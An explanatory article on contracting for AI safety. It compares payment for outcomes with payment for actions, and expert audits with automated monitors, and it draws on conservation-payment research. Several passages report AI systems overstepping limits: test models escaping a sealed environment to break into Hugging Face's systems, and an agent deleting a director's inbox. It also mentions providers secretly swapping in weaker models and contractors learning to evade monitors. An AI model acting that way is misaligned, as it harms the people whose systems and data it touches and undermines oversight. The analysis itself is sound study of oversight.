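# Expert audits or automated monitoring: how to check and pay for AI safety under contract

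## What does a contract for AI safety buy, and what can the buyer see?

In a contract for AI safety, a buyer pays a contractor to keep the harm from an AI system low. The payment can be a fee, a bonus or a lower insurance premium. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such agreements, the buyer is the principal and the contractor is the agent. "Buyer" and "contractor" are clearer here because "agent" in AI usually means a system that carries out tasks on its own.

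The buyer sees little of the safety work it pays for. It sees some of what the AI system does afterwards, but a year without an accident can result from careful testing or from luck. The buyer therefore has to decide what the contract should reward, and whether to check the system with expert examinations, monitoring software, or both. Conservation economists have compared the same two kinds of check, expert field visits and satellite images, but no study appears to have done so for AI.

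### Who buys, and from whom

Buyers include government agencies such as the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US federal government. In October 2026, the GSA put into effect a clause on safeguards in its contracts for large language models. The contractor that signs often did not build the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes supply chains in which one vendor develops the model, another hosts it and a third fits it into the finished product. The contractor stays responsible even for a model it does not control.

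A company that runs, say, its customer service on a provider's model is also a buyer, and the provider is its contractor. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) study the risk that the provider silently sends requests to a cheaper, weaker model, since the customer sees only its own prompts and the answers. Their hypothetical case uses two older Anthropic models. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the stronger model succeeded 61% of the time and the weaker one 50%, but the stronger one cost more than three times as much to run. A provider that made the swap would cut its costs by about 70%. The customer could learn almost nothing from one bad answer, since the stronger model also fails in 39% of tasks.

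The roles are easier to confuse in insurance, because the company that deploys an AI system pays the premium but the insurer is the buyer of safety. The insurer pays for accidents, so it gains from care that only the deployer can take, and it can pay for that care by charging a lower premium. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, works this way. It combines a technical standard and independent audits with policies whose price, Fortune (2025) reports, reflects how safe the system is. Most insurers are far from doing this. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced in their existing policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market in which insurers could not always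 tell whether a client used AI in its ordinary business.

### Actions and outcomes

Here, an action is safety work that the contractor does or skips, such as trying to break the system before release, fixing the faults it finds, keeping people on call for incidents, or continuing to serve the model it promised. An outcome is what happens once the system is in use. For example, an agent might leak customer records, a chatbot might invent a refund policy, or 3 answers in 1,000 might break the buyer's rules.

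A contract can target actions or outcomes. The GSA clause targets actions. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. The insurer Munich Re targets outcomes, with a policy that pays when a system's measured accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target. A test score from before release is not clearly either, because it describes the system rather than the work that went into it and does not record harm in use. It is best to treat the score as evidence about both actions and outcomes.

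In a made-up example, a contract runs for one year, and the buyer would bear the $5 million loss from one possible incident. Safety work costs the contractor $200,000 and cuts the chance of the incident from 10% to 2%. Expected harm is the chance of the incident times the loss.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Work done | Work skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safety work | $200,000 | $0 |
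| Chance of the $5 million incident | 2% | 10% |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Work and expected harm together | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The work costs $200,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm, a net gain of $200,000. Real buyers seldom know such figures. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer has to price both, though they are different kinds of event.

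### Why the work is hard to write into a contract

If the buyer in the illustration pays a flat $200,000 up front, the contractor can keep the money and do nothing, and nine times in ten no incident will reveal it. Moral hazard is this temptation to skip costly work that the buyer cannot observe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of the research behind that year's economics prize, says it arises when the parties' interests conflict and the buyer cannot measure everything the other side does. If either condition is absent, the problem disappears. An insurer that could see every careless act, for instance, could cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness.

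Even a buyer who can see the work must still specify what work it wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would fix the contractor's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, because people fail to foresee some circumstances and leave out others that would cost too much to draft or enforce. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court fill it. Other matters are "non-contractible" because the parties cannot observe them, or can observe them but cannot prove them to an outsider at a reasonable cost. Much safety work is probably of the kind that the parties can observe but cannot prove. The buyer and contractor may both know that the testing was half-hearted, but a judge may have no way to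 establish it.

The paper's main claim is that the instructions people give to an AI system have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts between people do. Its example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour, has no term for vases, so the robot knocks over a vase that is in its way. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because law and custom add an unwritten term that whoever breaks the vase pays for it, loses the job, or at least feels ashamed.

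A safety contract therefore has gaps at two levels. The contractor is a firm of people, so courts and reputation fill some of the gaps in what it promised. The AI system it supplies has no such backing unless someone builds it in. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Current language models learn many customs from human text, so many of them would probably spare the vase, but the general problem remains. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models taking a hacking test in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off for the exercise, got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A human tester would have understood that the job did not include that, even if the contract didn't say so. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British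 government's AI Security Institute, still lists which actions of a possibly misaligned AI a contract can cover as an open question.

### Why outcomes are a poor guide to the work

Paying for outcomes avoids some of the drafting problem, since the buyer does not have to list the work. But outcomes are noisy, meaning that chance or error makes them a weaker sign of whether the contractor did the work. In the illustration, the chance of an accident-free year is 98% if the contractor did the work and 90% if it did not. A buyer who began the year thinking the two equally likely should be 52% confident after an accident-free year that the contractor did the work. Few AI systems stay the same for ten months, and even ten accident-free years in a row, with the contractor behaving the same way throughout, would raise that confidence only to about 70%.

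The buyer learns more from an incident, which is five times as likely after skipped work as after finished work. It would lower the same buyer's confidence that the work was done to about 17%. But by then the harm has happened, and one careful contractor in fifty will have an incident anyway.

Frequent outcomes are less noisy. Over 100 independent tasks, the two models that Velasevic and colleagues compare would succeed 61 and 50 times on average. That 11-task gap is a little over twice the ordinary chance variation of about five, so the buyer would have fair grounds for suspicion. But the failures that happen often enough to count may not be the ones the buyer fears most, and a low rate of small errors does not necessarily mean a low chance of disaster.

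The cause of an incident can remain unclear even after it happens. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li writes as an actuary about OpenClaw, an AI agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the records were limited and the same system can respond differently to the same request. In such a case, an insurer cannot easily tell whether neglect or bad luck was the cause.

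### What the buyer pays for not seeing

The buyer in the illustration would need no check if the contractor had to pay the full $5 million itself and could afford to. The contractor would then spend $200,000 to avoid $400,000 of expected loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general version of this arrangement as selling the project to the agent. It works if the contractor has enough wealth and does not mind risk.

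A contractor's losses are usually capped, either by bankruptcy or by the contract. This is called limited liability. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability for most kinds of harm to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. After a termination for cause, the GSA clause caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order. In the simplest models the cap is zero, so the buyer can withhold payment but can never collect money from the contractor.

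When the buyer cannot threaten a large loss, it has to offer a large enough reward, so on average the contractor is paid more than the work costs. Economists call the excess a rent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in abstract units. Careful work costs the contractor 2 and produces the best result five times in six. Cheaper work costs 1 and produces it half the time. The least expensive contract that secures careful work pays 3 for the best result and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 on average, because with any smaller bonus the contractor would profit more from the cheaper work. A buyer who could see the work would pay only 2, so the rent is 0.5.

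That model assumes that neither side minds risk, but many contractors do. They prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. A small firm will ask for extra money if its income for the year depends on avoiding an accident that could happen despite good work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that pay should therefore depend less on performance where performance is a less reliable sign of effort.

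In the illustration, the safety work is worth buying only if the checks and the rent together cost less than $200,000. A buyer who spent $150,000 on checks and left the contractor a rent of $80,000 would have done better to accept the 10% risk. Checks use up people's time and computing power, while a rent only moves money from the buyer to the contractor, but a dollar spent on either costs the buyer the same.

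### Two ways to look

An expert audit is an examination by skilled people with access to the system and its records. Audits take place at intervals, perhaps before release and then once a year, and each one is expensive. The auditors in the start-up's insurance scheme try to make an AI agent invent facts, leak data or do something dangerous. Auditors can also examine the contractor's work, for example by reading test records, questioning engineers and checking that the contractor fixed the faults it says it fixed.

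An automated monitor is software that checks behaviour or records continuously, at a low price per check. It may follow a fixed rule, such as a search for card numbers in outgoing messages, or it may be an AI model that reads each conversation and judges whether it broke the buyer's policy. Either kind needs access to the data it checks. The GSA clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that systems which work through intermediate steps must offer an audit trail that other software can query. A monitor can also check the contractor's actions if it has access to the contractor's test logs and repair records.

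With either kind of check, the contractor passes with probability *p* if it did the safety work and probability *q* if it did not. A perfect check has a *p* of 100% and a *q* of 0%, and a check is worthless if the two are equal. Outcomes can be described the same way. In the illustration, an accident-free year has a *p* of 98% and a *q* of 90%, so it is close to worthless as a check on the safety work.

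The buyer has to choose what to pay for and how to check it, and each choice limits the other. Paying for outcomes requires a check that can detect them, including leaks that nobody reports, and it makes the contractor's pay depend partly on luck. Paying for actions requires a check that can distinguish work that was done from work that was only documented. In both cases the rent depends partly on *p* and *q*, so a cheap monitor that makes many mistakes can cost the buyer more in rent than it saves in fees. An excellent audit, however, can use up the whole $200,000 by itself.

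## Should the contract pay for outcomes or for actions?

Paying for outcomes works well when the outcomes are frequent and easy to count, such as wrong answers. It is usually far too expensive for rare and serious harm, unless the contractor can afford to lose a lot of money. The arithmetic for a contract with a single pass-or-fail check is enough to show why.

### The price of a pass-or-fail contract

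Suppose the contractor is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average profit, and has limited liability, with its losses capped at zero. The safety work costs the contractor *c*, and the buyer pays a bonus if the contractor passes a check and nothing if it fails.

A contractor that does the work passes with probability *p*, so on average it earns *p* times the bonus, minus *c*. A contractor that skips the work earns *q* times the bonus. Doing the work is therefore at least as profitable as skipping it only if *p* − *q*, multiplied by the bonus, is at least *c*. The smallest bonus that works is

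bonus = *c* / (*p* − *q*)

Dütting and colleagues give the same rule for teams. Each member's pay for success must equal the cost of that member's work divided by how much the work raises the chance of success. A member whose work does little to raise that chance is expensive to motivate, because the team will probably succeed without it.

The contractor collects the bonus with probability *p*, and the check itself has a price, *m*. The buyer therefore expects to pay

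*m* + *cp* / (*p* − *q*)

Of this sum, *m* pays for the check, *c* covers the work, and the remainder, *cq* / (*p* − *q*), is the contractor's rent. The rent is zero if a contractor that skips the work can never pass, and it grows without limit as *q* approaches *p*. For a given *c*, the rent depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*, so even a check that fails half of the contractors that do the work leaves no rent if it fails every contractor that skips it.

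In the running example, the work prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so the buyer gains only if it expects to pay less than that. Since the work alone costs $200,000, even a free check is worth using only if *q* is less than half of *p*.

The formula covers both ways of paying. A buyer who pays for actions needs an auditor or a monitor to examine the work, and *m* can be large. A buyer who pays for outcomes waits to see what happens, which is a free but noisy check if the harm is obvious when it occurs.

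### Paying for a year without an incident

In the running example, safety work raises the chance of an incident-free year by only 8 percentage points, from 90% to 98%, so the bonus has to be $200,000 divided by 0.08, or $2.5 million. The buyer expects to pay $2.45 million to prevent $400,000 of expected harm. The buyer would be much better off buying no safety work and bearing the $500,000 of expected harm.

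Another weakness, Dütting and colleagues warn, is that optimal contracts depend on exact knowledge of costs and probabilities, so small errors can make them fail. Suppose the buyer believes the work cuts the chance of an incident to 2%, but it really cuts it to 4%. The work then adds only $150,000 to the contractor's expected bonus, which is less than the work costs. The contractor skips the work, but the buyer still pays $2.25 million on average.

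The result is very different when outcomes are frequent. In the secret model swap that Velasevic and colleagues study, the success rate falls from 61% to 50%. Suppose the customer pays a flat fee that covers the weaker model, plus a bonus if at least 56 of 100 independent tasks succeed. A provider that runs the stronger model earns the bonus about 87% of the time, and one that makes the swap earns it about 14% of the time. If the bonus is just large enough to make the swap unprofitable, the honest provider's expected bonus is only about 19% more than the extra cost of running the stronger model. Raising the threshold to 60 successes reduces that excess to about 5%, but the honest provider then misses the bonus almost 40% of the time.

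### Fines, bonds and insurance

Paying for an incident-free year becomes workable if the contractor can pay a fine. Suppose the buyer pays a fee of $250,000 at the start and the contractor owes $2.5 million if an incident happens. A careful contractor expects to pay $50,000 in fines, which leaves $200,000 to cover the work. A careless one expects to pay $250,000, which is the whole fee. A slightly larger fine makes being careful strictly better for the contractor, and the buyer's expected net cost is about $200,000.

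The fine gives the contractor the same incentive as the bonus, since an incident makes it $2.5 million worse off under either contract. But the fine comes out of the contractor's money instead of the buyer's. Every dollar the contractor can lose, net of its fee, saves the buyer a dollar. If the contractor can lose $1 million, the buyer's expected payment falls from $2.45 million to $1.45 million. The contract is worthwhile for the buyer only if the contractor can lose more than $2.05 million.

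Some contractors could easily pay such a fine but have not agreed to. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) justifies limited liability partly on the grounds that the buyer has more money than the contractor. But a small company that buys from a large AI developer has less. Under OpenAI's standard liability cap, for example, the customer can usually recover no more than a year's payments. The customer is therefore in roughly the same position as the buyer who can only offer a bonus, even though the developer is rich.

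Other contractors are too small to pay. A firm with $300,000 in assets would lose at most $300,000 to a $2.5 million fine, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest. The buyer could ask for a bond, money the contractor deposits with a third party and forfeits after an incident. A bond proves that the contractor can pay, but it ties up capital. If capital costs the contractor 8% a year, a $2.5 million bond costs $200,000 for one year, which is the whole net gain from the safety work. Requiring a bond also shuts out small firms, including any that are good at the work.

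The contractor might instead insure itself against the fine. If the policy covered the whole fine, the contractor would lose nothing after an incident and would have no incentive to prevent one. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), proved that when an insurer cannot see how careful its customer is, the best policy includes a deductible, a part of the loss that the customer bears. A deductible alone is enough if care changes the chance of an accident but not its size, and the insurer does not mind risk. The running example meets these conditions, and its deductible would have to be at least $2.5 million to make the work worth doing. A contractor too small to pay the fine could not pay that deductible either. Insurance can therefore help a small contractor only if the insurer checks the work, and the insurer then has to choose between audits and monitors, as the buyer did.

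### A contractor that dislikes risk

Even a contractor that can pay the fine may not want to risk it. One careful contractor in fifty loses $2.5 million through bad luck, and a cautious firm will want a higher fee for taking that risk. Economists often study this problem with a linear model, in which the contractor receives a fixed fee plus a share *b* of some measured result.

The contractor does an amount of work *e*, and the measured result is *e* plus random noise with mean zero and variance *s*. The work costs the contractor *ke*²/2, so a larger *k* makes the cost of each additional unit rise faster. A contractor with risk aversion *r* values risky pay at its average minus *rb*²*s*/2, which is the extra pay the contractor needs to accept the risk.

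The contractor works until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at *e* = *b*/*k*. The buyer can adjust the fixed fee until the contractor only just accepts, so the buyer ends up paying for both the work and the risk. It therefore chooses the share that makes the following sum as large as possible:

*b*/*k* − *b*²/(2*k*) − *rb*²*s*/2

The first term is the value of the work, the second its cost, and the third the price of the risk. The best share is

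*b* = 1 / (1 + *rks*)

A contractor that does not mind risk should receive the full value of the result, which amounts to selling the project to the contractor. Otherwise, the contractor's share should fall as noise increases. If *rks* equals 1, the share is one half. If the noise variance then triples, the share falls to one quarter and the contractor does half as much work. The share should also be smaller when *k* is larger, because extra pay then brings little extra work.

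The model suits frequent results, such as monthly error counts, better than a single rare incident, but the running example still shows roughly how noisy rare harm is. With careful work, the buyer's yearly loss averages $100,000. The safety work lowers that average by only $400,000, while the standard deviation is $700,000.

Risk aversion also changes which checks the buyer should prefer. With a risk-neutral contractor, a threshold of 60 successes cost the buyer less than one of 56. But the higher threshold often withholds the bonus from honest contractors, so a risk-averse contractor might refuse the contract or demand so much extra pay for the risk that the threshold of 56 becomes cheaper.

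### When an extra signal is worth using

A buyer can make pay depend on several things, such as both the incident record and an audit. Holmstrom showed that when the contractor is risk-averse, adding a signal to the contract can make both sides better off if it provides information about the contractor's work that the outcome doesn't. Otherwise the signal is worthless, because it adds only randomness.

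The result holds however noisy the signal is, as long as the signal costs nothing to collect and use. The buyer can attach a very small payment to a very noisy signal, which adds almost no risk even for a cautious contractor and still strengthens the incentive slightly.

The signal can also be about events outside the contractor's control. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part he isn't responsible for. If the owner can tell which part failed, the contract should pay the repairman more, for the same running time, when the failure was not his responsibility. An AI buyer could likewise adjust the contractor's pay when evidence shows that an incident began in the hosting company's systems rather than in the contractor's model.

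An incident-free year is almost useless as the only basis for payment, but it is worth adding to another check. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the buyer has a free check of the contractor's records that careful contractors pass 95% of the time and careless ones 50%. If the bonus depends on this check alone, the expected payment is about $422,000, which is more than the work is worth to the buyer. Suppose instead that the contractor earns the bonus only if it passes the check and has no incident. If the check's errors are unrelated to incidents, a careful contractor earns the bonus 93.1% of the time and a careless one 45%. The expected payment falls to about $387,000, and the contract becomes worthwhile.

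Holmstrom's theorem does not give the value of a signal, and real checks cost money. He mentions that the buyer can save by paying for checks only after a bad outcome or only in randomly chosen cases. If the buyer investigated only after incidents, it would pay nothing for investigations in 98% of a careful contractor's years, and an investigation could spare that contractor a fine for bad luck.

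### The case for outcomes

Economists who study payments to landowners for conservation, such as White and Hanley, call payment for results an output contract and payment for specified work an input contract. The main argument for output contracts is that the contractor usually knows more than the buyer about which work helps. The contractor also learns more after signing, for instance that one part of the system is much riskier than expected. An output contract lets it move its effort there at once, while an input contract may require it to keep doing tests it knows are useless. With an output contract, the buyer also doesn't have to write a list of required work, which will be incomplete.

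*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) applies this argument to AI services. In the paper's setup, a contractor chooses which language model to run and how many tokens, or pieces of text, it can generate for each task. The buyer sees only the quality of the answer and pays the contractor a share of the answer's value. Accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens, then levels off at a ceiling that is higher for the stronger model.

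If the buyer offers the contractor too small a share, the contractor runs nothing. As the share rises, the contractor buys more tokens, then switches all at once to the stronger model when its extra accuracy justifies its price. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, accuracy topped out at 50% and 82%, and the predicted switch comes at a share of about 0.37. A buyer who offers slightly less gets the weaker model and much worse answers.

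To test the predictions, Sreenivas and Larson first measured how the accuracy of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, grew with the number of tokens on two sets of test questions. They then used a learning algorithm as the contractor. In each of 2,000 rounds, the share was set at random, and the algorithm chose a model and a token budget for 16 questions. It learned from its profits, without access to the fitted accuracy curves. In the table, a share of 1 would give the contractor the full value of the answer.

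| Pair of models, mathematics problems | Predicted share at the switch | Learned share at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |

The learned values are within about 12% of the predictions. In two other pairings, the algorithm settled on the model that is always more profitable according to the theory. A second algorithm, playing the buyer, tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against the trained contractor and ended close to the theory's recommended share. Larger language models followed the theory less closely when they played the contractor. They chose the stronger model more often as the share rose, but bought fewer tokens than the most profitable amount.

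These experiments support the theory of outcome pay for ordinary quality. They are less informative about real markets, because Sreenivas and Larson used small models and set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels where a switch would occur. The questions also have known answers, so the buyer can measure quality on every task. A fixed cost of checking each answer does not change the best share in their model, but the buyer is better off offering no contract if that cost is large enough. The checking cost plays the same role as *m* in the pass-or-fail formula. A safety buyer usually has no list of correct answers, and the failures it fears most may never appear among the tasks it can score.

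Their criticism of payment per token also shows how badly paying for actions can go. Tokens measure work, but a contractor paid for each one has a reason to write too much, overthink easy problems, or secretly run a cheaper model. This is one case of a wider problem in which contractors do the work the buyer measures and neglect the rest.

### When the buyer does not know what the contractor can do

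Sreenivas and Larson assume that the buyer knows the available models and their costs. In Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), by contrast, the buyer knows only some of the actions the contractor could take and cannot say how likely it is that others exist. The buyer therefore judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to, whatever other actions the contractor has available.

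Suppose the contract gives the contractor one third of the output, and the buyer knows of an action that would earn the contractor an expected profit of 400. The contractor will choose an action unknown to the buyer only if it earns at least as much. Since the buyer keeps two dollars for every dollar it pays out, its expected return is at least 800 whatever the contractor does. A fixed share of output therefore turns the contractor's minimum earnings into a minimum for the buyer too. Carroll proves that no other kind of contract offers a better guarantee than the best of these fixed-share, or linear, contracts.

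The best share is the square root of the action's cost divided by its expected output. If the known action costs 100 and produces 900, the share is one third and the buyer's guarantee is 400. Carroll also considers a buyer who observes measures other than output and knows something about how they relate to cost. The best contract then bases payment on the sum of output and these measures, each with a fixed weight, so payment could also depend on the results of audits and monitors.

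This looks like a strong argument for paying for outcomes in AI, where buyers often do not know what a system or its supplier might do. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the result assumes the contractor cannot take actions that could severely harm the buyer, such as corporate sabotage. Its researchers do not want to make that assumption when the contractor is an AI agent.

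Suppose that, in the same example, an unknown action produces 2,700 half the time and a loss of 10,000 otherwise. The contractor receives 900 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, or 450 on average, so it prefers this action to the safe one, which earns it 400. The buyer loses 4,100 on average instead of receiving the 800 it thought was guaranteed. The guarantee fails because the contractor shares the gains but not the losses.

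Carroll's model can allow for a worst loss of known size, but the buyer must then pay the contractor a share of the difference between the actual result and the worst possible one. If the worst result is a $5 million loss, a one-third share comes to about $1.7 million in a year when nothing goes wrong and the project produces nothing. As with the $2.5 million bonus, the buyer pays a large sum mainly for a disaster that did not happen. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the contractor could gain a great deal from bad behaviour, for example by stealing all the output. UK AISI lists as an open problem how best to weigh a lower chance of harm against a less useful AI system.

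### The case for actions

Outcome pay becomes more expensive as harm becomes rarer, even if the expected harm stays the same. In the last row of the table, the incident is ten times less likely than in the running example but costs $50 million. The safety work still prevents $400,000 of expected harm, yet the bonus rises to $25 million.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Chance of bonus, work done | Chance of bonus, work skipped | Bonus needed | Expected payment |
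|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 98% | 90% | $2.5 million | $2.45 million |
| Half of all incidents come to light after payment | 99% | 95% | $5 million | $4.95 million |
| Incident ten times rarer and ten times costlier | 99.8% | 99% | $25 million | $24.95 million |

The middle row shows the effect of late discovery. The buyer may learn of a data leak long after the contract has ended, when the contractor has already received its bonus. The buyer can hold back the money for longer, but the contractor will want compensation for the wait. A fine has the same weakness if the contractor goes out of business before anyone finds the damage.

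Checking the work avoids these problems because the buyer does not have to wait for harm. Suppose a check costs $50,000, and careful contractors pass it 95% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time. The buyer's expected payment in the running example is then about $274,000, or $126,000 less than the harm the work prevents. The figures are the same for the rarer and costlier incident because the chance of passing depends on the work, not on whether an incident happened. A careful contractor also faces less risk, since an incident alone does not make it lose the bonus.

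But the calculation assumes that the buyer has asked for the right work. If the required tests do nothing to prevent the incident, the contractor can pass an excellent check every year while the chance of harm stays at 10%. Choosing the wrong tests is the buyer's problem under an action contract, whereas it would have been mainly the contractor's under an outcome contract. The buyer therefore needs evidence that the work reduces harm, as well as a reliable way to check that the contractor did it.

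## What happened when other fields faced the same choice?

Conservation agencies faced this choice before AI buyers did. The agency is the buyer, and the contractor is a landholder who promises to fence, weed or replant. The agency cannot watch the work, and a drought or fire can spoil even a careful landholder's results. The agency can pay for the work or for the state of the land, and it can send experts to check or use satellite images.

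### Work that may not help

Most farm schemes of this kind in the European Union pay for actions. *Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) gives two reasons: governments think actions are easier to observe, and the results depend on many things the farmer does not control.

In 2011, the European Court of Auditors concluded that very little information existed on the environmental benefits of these schemes. *The Role of Measurement Problems and Monitoring in PES Schemes* (Meijerink, 2008) describes an earlier evaluation that found them less effective than assumed. Many schemes had vague goals and no baseline for measuring progress. Farmers could pass their checks for years without anyone knowing whether wildlife had benefited.

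An AI buyer who pays for a fixed list of tests runs the same risk and would have more trouble discovering the mistake. An agency can survey the land, but serious AI incidents are too rare for one buyer to learn much from its own records about which tests prevent them.

Meijerink argues that paying only for results works only if the results depend almost entirely on what the landholder does. If farmers build barriers against soil erosion and little rain falls that year, little soil washes away with or without the barriers, so the agency paying them learns almost nothing about their work from the result. A year without AI incidents is uninformative for the same reason. The agency can look up the rainfall and allow for it. An AI buyer can allow for how heavily people used a system, but can't measure how hard attackers tried to break it.

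Some environmental results also depend on several landholders, so one person's neglect can undo the others' work. An agency can hold the whole group responsible and let its members monitor each other, though each member may leave the work to the others. AI supply chains raise the same difficulty. The US government's clause holds the contractor that signs responsible for the whole chain. This is simpler for the buyer, but it gives the other companies an incentive only if the contractor passes it on.

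Failing a check also has to have consequences. Meijerink cites the observation that people who run conservation payments in poor countries often pay landholders who did not deliver, because they don't want to damage the relationship. Landholders who expect to be paid anyway have no reason to try to pass the check, however accurate it is. A company that has built its business on one AI supplier's model may be just as reluctant to withhold payment.

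### A local expert or a satellite

The closest precedent for the choice between expert audits and automated monitoring comes from the wheat belt of Western Australia. *Monitoring of Compliance in Western Australian Conservation Contracts* (Crowe, White and Pannell, 2010) compares field assessment by a local expert with assessment by satellite. It examines how each affects an agency's choice between paying landholders for labour and paying for the environmental services that the labour produces.

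The same economists' model in *The impact of inaccurate and costly assessment in payments for environmental services* (2010) suggests that an agency paying for environmental services in this region should prefer field assessment by a scientist to the satellite.

The satellite probably lost to field surveys because it was less accurate. Price was not the reason, since White and Hanley describe remote sensing in the same part of Australia as reasonably inexpensive, and field surveys as costly because the region is so remote. In Crowe and colleagues' model, assessment errors affect both how much work the landholder chooses to do and how large an incentive payment the agency should offer. By the pass-rate formula, such errors can raise the rent by more than the cheaper check saves.

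They also found that such contracts may be feasible only if the agency can observe what the landholder does during the contract, so even an agency that pays for results may need some way to monitor the work.

Satellites have become more useful since 2010. Community News' *satellite detects illegal clearing* reports that two satellites have photographed Western Australia every five days since 2017. When the images show cleared vegetation, the state regulator checks its records for a permit to clear that place. The state is too large to assess with field surveys alone, according to WABSI's *Remote sensing of native vegetation extent and condition*, which studied how satellite data could complement them.

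But spotting cleared land is easier than judging the condition of a wood. Good woodland in this region has shrubs, a layer of plant litter and healthy soil under the trees. Degraded woodland may still have the trees, but with weeds and compacted soil beneath them, so the two can look much alike from above. AI monitors probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. A program can easily find a card number in an outgoing message, but would have much more trouble judging whether engineers understood why a test failed or just patched the symptom.

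The satellite comparison may also make automated monitoring look more reliable than it would be for AI. A landholder has few ways to make weeds look like shrubs from orbit, so an error rate that the agency measures this year will probably hold next year. An AI contractor, however, can learn what a monitor flags and adjust the system or the records to avoid being flagged. On the other hand, an AI monitor can read every conversation in full, while a satellite sees a shrub in far less detail. The Australian result is therefore a reason to compare accuracy as well as price, but it can't show which check is better for AI.

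### When a check is worth its price

Checks give the contractor an incentive, and they also help the buyer decide what to do next. *Monitoring of Compliance in Australian Conservation Contracts* (Crowe, White and colleagues, 2008) studied only the second use. In its model, "nature" decides whether a scheme succeeds, and the landholder never reacts to being checked.

The case is salmon gum woodland, again in the Western Australian wheat belt. The land is in one of four states: good woodland, lightly degraded woodland, badly degraded woodland or farmland. Each year the agency chooses between a revegetation contract, a cheaper maintenance contract and no contract. Its choice changes the odds that the land moves from one state to another.

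| Contract | Cost per hectare per year | Chance that lightly degraded woodland becomes good within a year | Chance that good woodland becomes farmland within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 10% |
| Maintenance | $42 | 10% | 0% |
| Revegetation | $86 | 50% | 0% |

Crowe and colleagues used aerial photographs taken between 1962 and 2004 to estimate the odds without a contract, then adapted those odds for the two contracts. They valued good woodland at $91 per hectare a year to the public and lightly degraded woodland at $46, using figures from a survey of what people in another Australian state would pay to keep such land.

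The agency does not know what state the land is in, so it starts with a probability for each state. It can pay a local expert $8 per hectare for an assessment that is right 80% of the time. After each assessment it updates the probabilities and chooses the next contract. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means the agency sees only imperfect signs of the true state, and "Markov" means the odds for next year depend on the present state and not on how the land got there.

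An agency that plans only three years ahead should never pay for an assessment. Its best plan is either to do nothing or to pay for one year of revegetation and then stop, and no expert report would change that. With a five-year plan, an assessment is worth its cost in some cases. If the land is equally likely to be lightly or badly degraded, the best plan that begins with an assessment is worth $63.50 per hectare, compared with $59 for the best plan that begins without one. If the agency is already sure that the woodland is in good condition, an assessment is a waste of money however far ahead the agency plans.

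With a ten-year plan, the reported gains from monitoring are much larger, at $196 to $219 per hectare for revegetation contracts and $71 to $125 for maintenance contracts. The revegetation figures look too high. Under the paper's own probabilities and values, revegetating lightly degraded woodland for two years and then stopping, without ever assessing it, is worth about $262 per hectare over ten years. Plans that begin with revegetation and an assessment are worth $281 to $289 on the same land, so monitoring adds at most about $27 there, which is still a good return on an $8 assessment.

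The same reasoning applies to an AI buyer that can stop using a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the system in the running example for a year earns the buyer $250,000 before any harm. The buyer thinks the contractor is equally likely to have done the safety work or skipped it. Expected harm is then $300,000, the average of $100,000 if the work was done and $500,000 if it was skipped, so the buyer should not use the system. A perfect check would let the buyer use it only when the work was done, gaining $150,000 half the time. The check is therefore worth $75,000 on average, even if it doesn't change how the contractor behaves.

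The value of a check probably depends on how many decisions the buyer still has to make, not on how many years the contract runs. White and Hanley say that better woodland management takes about three years to have any effect and six to ten years to make a significant difference. But AI suppliers replace their models within months, and a buyer that can restrict or switch systems every month has twelve decisions in a one-year contract. A buyer that cannot switch gets much less from the same information and has to justify the check by its effect on the contractor.

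### When the buyer does not know what the work costs

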